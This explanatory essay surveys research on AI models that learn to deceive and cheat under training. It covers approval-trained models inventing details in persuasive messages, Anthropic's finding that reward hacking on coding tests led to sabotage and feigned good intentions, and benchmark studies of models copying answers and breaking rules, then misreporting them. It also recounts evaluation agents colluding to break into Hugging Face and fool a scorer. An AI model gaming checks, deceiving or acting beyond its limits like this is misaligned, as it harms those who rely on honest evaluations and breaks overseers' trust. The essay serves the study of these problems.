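OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes the effect of approval hard to isolate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, only on an audience's reactions. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful and keep to the source.

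For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two versions of the message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose the version they preferred. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Neither method uses a numerical reward, but the audience's choice serves the same purpose.

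El and Zou then tested the models on another 1,024 items per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and looked for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
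|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The audience saw only the two messages, so it couldn't tell invented details from real ones. Customers who rate a chatbot on the spot have the same problem. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article gave the death toll as at least 78.

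El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. With these included, harmful content increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. Counting populism as harmful is debatable because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can express what voters sincerely think.

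The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look larger and neater than it was. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama with text feedback and the rise came from Qwen with the simpler method.

Some of the changes are also small enough to be chance. Llama's rise in deceptive sales pitches is about three more pitches in 1,024. Only two of the six changes in the table, Qwen's rise on social media and Llama's fall, exceed two standard errors when the messages before and after training are treated as independent samples. El and Zou report small standard deviations, but those come from running the GPT-4o check three times and don't measure how much the results would vary if a model wrote a new set of messages.

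The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education and income instead of by life story, the trained models still won more contests. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

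Simulated buyers predicted real people's choices well in the one case El and Zou checked. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. But like the simulated buyers, these people were choosing between descriptions of products they had never used. A real customer can read other reviews, or receive the watch case and find that it isn't silicone. El and Zou point out that real users can penalise invented claims in this way, which might reduce the deception.

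The paper presents its results as evidence about competition, and its title refers to an essay on how rivalry pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value. But in training, each model's message competed only with another version written by the same model. A monopolist that rewarded its chatbot for every sale would create the same incentive to exaggerate.

This was an experiment, so there was no product to withdraw. El and Zou suggest checking for deception during training, but warn that separate checks can't cover every kind of harm. OpenAI's service for customising its models refused their election data, but they knew of no similar restriction on training for sales or social media.

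### What models learn from cheating on tests

A model can sometimes pass a unit test without writing a program that works. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it succeeds at this. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They rewarded the model for passing the tests, although the intended outcome was a working program.

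The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to seem better intentioned than it was. When they asked it to work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

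Ordinary RLHF only partly fixed the model. Afterwards, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that such shortcuts were acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that when a model cheats even though cheating seems forbidden, training also strengthens whatever else it associates with breaking rules, and that permission keeps it from associating the shortcut with rule-breaking.

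Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude. The technique reduces the spread of bad behaviour but doesn't fix the reward, because a model that cheats with permission can still earn the reward without writing a working program. The experiment shows what can happen but not how often, since the researchers gave the model the information about cheating and chose tasks that were vulnerable to it.

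In 2026, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of models it had already trained, including an internal research model, and found related changes in training runs that nobody had designed to study cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned the reward, so training reinforced the copying. OpenAI found that models cheated in this general way more often over the training runs it reviewed, mostly by finding existing answers on public websites or in a project's history.

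The models also increasingly looked for ways around the limits of their environment, particularly when the tools they needed were missing or broken. They sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automatic graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

This review is weaker evidence about causes than Anthropic's experiment, because OpenAI had no matching run in which cheating went unrewarded. The models might have cheated more partly because they were becoming more capable. But the review does show that rewarded cheating arises in ordinary training. OpenAI also acknowledges that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts, since people often want an agent to find a quicker route.

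### How often current models cheat

In a Scale AI study, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the tests in five sets of tasks. Language models read the record of each attempt and judged whether the pass was legitimate. An attempt counted as a confirmed violation only if it showed a specific way around the task, evidence that the tested model chose it knowingly, and a link to the grade.

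The highest rates were on SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to make changes to real software projects. The projects' own developers made these changes long ago, so the answer may still be in the model's copy of the project or on the internet. These results cover only tasks that the model passed:

| Model | Developer | Tasks passed | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 12 (24%) |
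| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0 (0%) |

A task counts as a violation if the model cheated in any passing attempt, so the share of individual attempts that involved cheating may be lower. Rates were also much lower on some other tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of the tasks it passed and Fable 5 on about 1.5%.

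The sharp fall in the cheating rate among the newest models is hard to interpret. A small part of it comes from how the rate is calculated, because only passed tasks count and a model that stops cheating may fail. Of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have passed at least 63 of the tasks on which Sol had cheated.

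Possible reasons for the fall include better training and the models' unequal access to project histories and the internet. Luo and colleagues did not equalize this access and do not credit the fall to better alignment. A model with a rate of zero may not have looked for the answer, or there may have been no answer for it to find.

The judgements are also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves and agreed in 34 of them on whether the pass was legitimate. One was consistently stricter than the other. The automatic judges matched the researchers in all 31 cases where the two fully agreed, but those were presumably the clearest cases.

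In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects. To prevent unequal access to answers, he blocked the internet and deleted all later work from the project histories. Nearly every model looked for an answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui concludes that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

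That fits what OpenAI found in its own training runs, but Gui had no access to the training of the models he tested. His count may also include some honest work, because he classed looking through the computer's installed packages as a serious form of cheating, though one of the tasks was to fix a package's dependencies. The study did not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't explain their low rates.

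The UK government's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. When the testers later asked the models whether they had cheated, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

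These rates can't be averaged because the studies count different things. Gui counts attempts to cheat, including failed ones, while Luo and colleagues count only passes. All the studies measure finished models, so the share of rewards that cheating earns during training could be higher or lower, depending on how well a developer has secured its tasks.

Luo and colleagues also tried to repair three tasks. In one, they removed the solution from the project's history, so the original cheat no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. In another, models had to reconstruct the design of an industrial robot, and three had downloaded a published description. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model made three new attempts. Only one attempt passed, by Fable 5, and it did so without cheating.

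### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of how well they could exploit known software flaws. A pass was supposed to show that an agent could exploit a particular flaw, but some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer so that they could make a false pass look genuine. OpenAI's technical report says instead that they were looking for solutions online. Greenblatt (2026), one of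 the investigators, lists both motives in a summary with the same title and says learning about the scorer was the most common. The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer, since METR understood that it didn't run the check they were trying to defeat. The exact mix of motives is uncertain because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. The agents earned no reward for what they did, since this was an evaluation, but the model behind most of the attack came from training in which OpenAI later found that cheating had been rewarded. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after earlier warning signs had not led it to stop the agents for good. It has since announced stricter isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to training.

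### Influencing a person and finding a gap in a checker

A system can gradually learn to influence people, because a slightly warmer reply gets slightly more approval. Training can therefore move towards flattery without the system discovering a trick. By contrast, a gap in an automatic checker usually brings no reward until the system finds it, and then it may bring the full reward every time.

Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time, and one attempt in 10,000 happens to use a shortcut that always passes. The first 10,000 attempts will include about 500 honest passes and one false one, so the reward will look almost perfect. But the average reward per attempt is 20 times higher for the shortcut than for honest work, so training will strongly favour the shortcut once the system has found it.

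Capable models don't have to find a shortcut by accident. They may already know common ones, as Anthropic's model did, or they can search for one during a single attempt. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents were more likely to join in cheating when they had longer to reason. Seeing the checker may also make cheating more likely. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see how the first set was scored.

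A gap in a checker is easier to fix than people's preference for agreement, because the gap is in a specific place. Engineers can close it, repeat the cheat to confirm that it fails, and test for other ways to cheat. The preference for agreement varies from person to person. Designers can give people more information or ask for their judgment later, but they can't remove the preference.

Cheating on a test also tends to leave better evidence than flattery does. If a model copies a solution, the record usually shows where it came from, unless the model altered the record. A thumbs-up for flattery looks the same as one for good advice, so someone has to judge whether the model's praise was deserved, and people who enjoyed it may not be the best judges.

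Language models that grade other models' work can be open to persuasion and can also have fixed gaps in what they check. The audience in El and Zou's experiment was a program, but it responded to sales pitches much as people did. OpenAI lists persuading such a grader as a form of reward hacking. The judge that accepted empty answers to maths problems is an example of a fixed gap.

People have an advantage over any automatic checker because they can report a problem nobody asked about. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when its testers said that GPT-4o felt slightly off. A thumbs-up button would not have recorded what they noticed, nor would tests written before anyone had thought of the problem.
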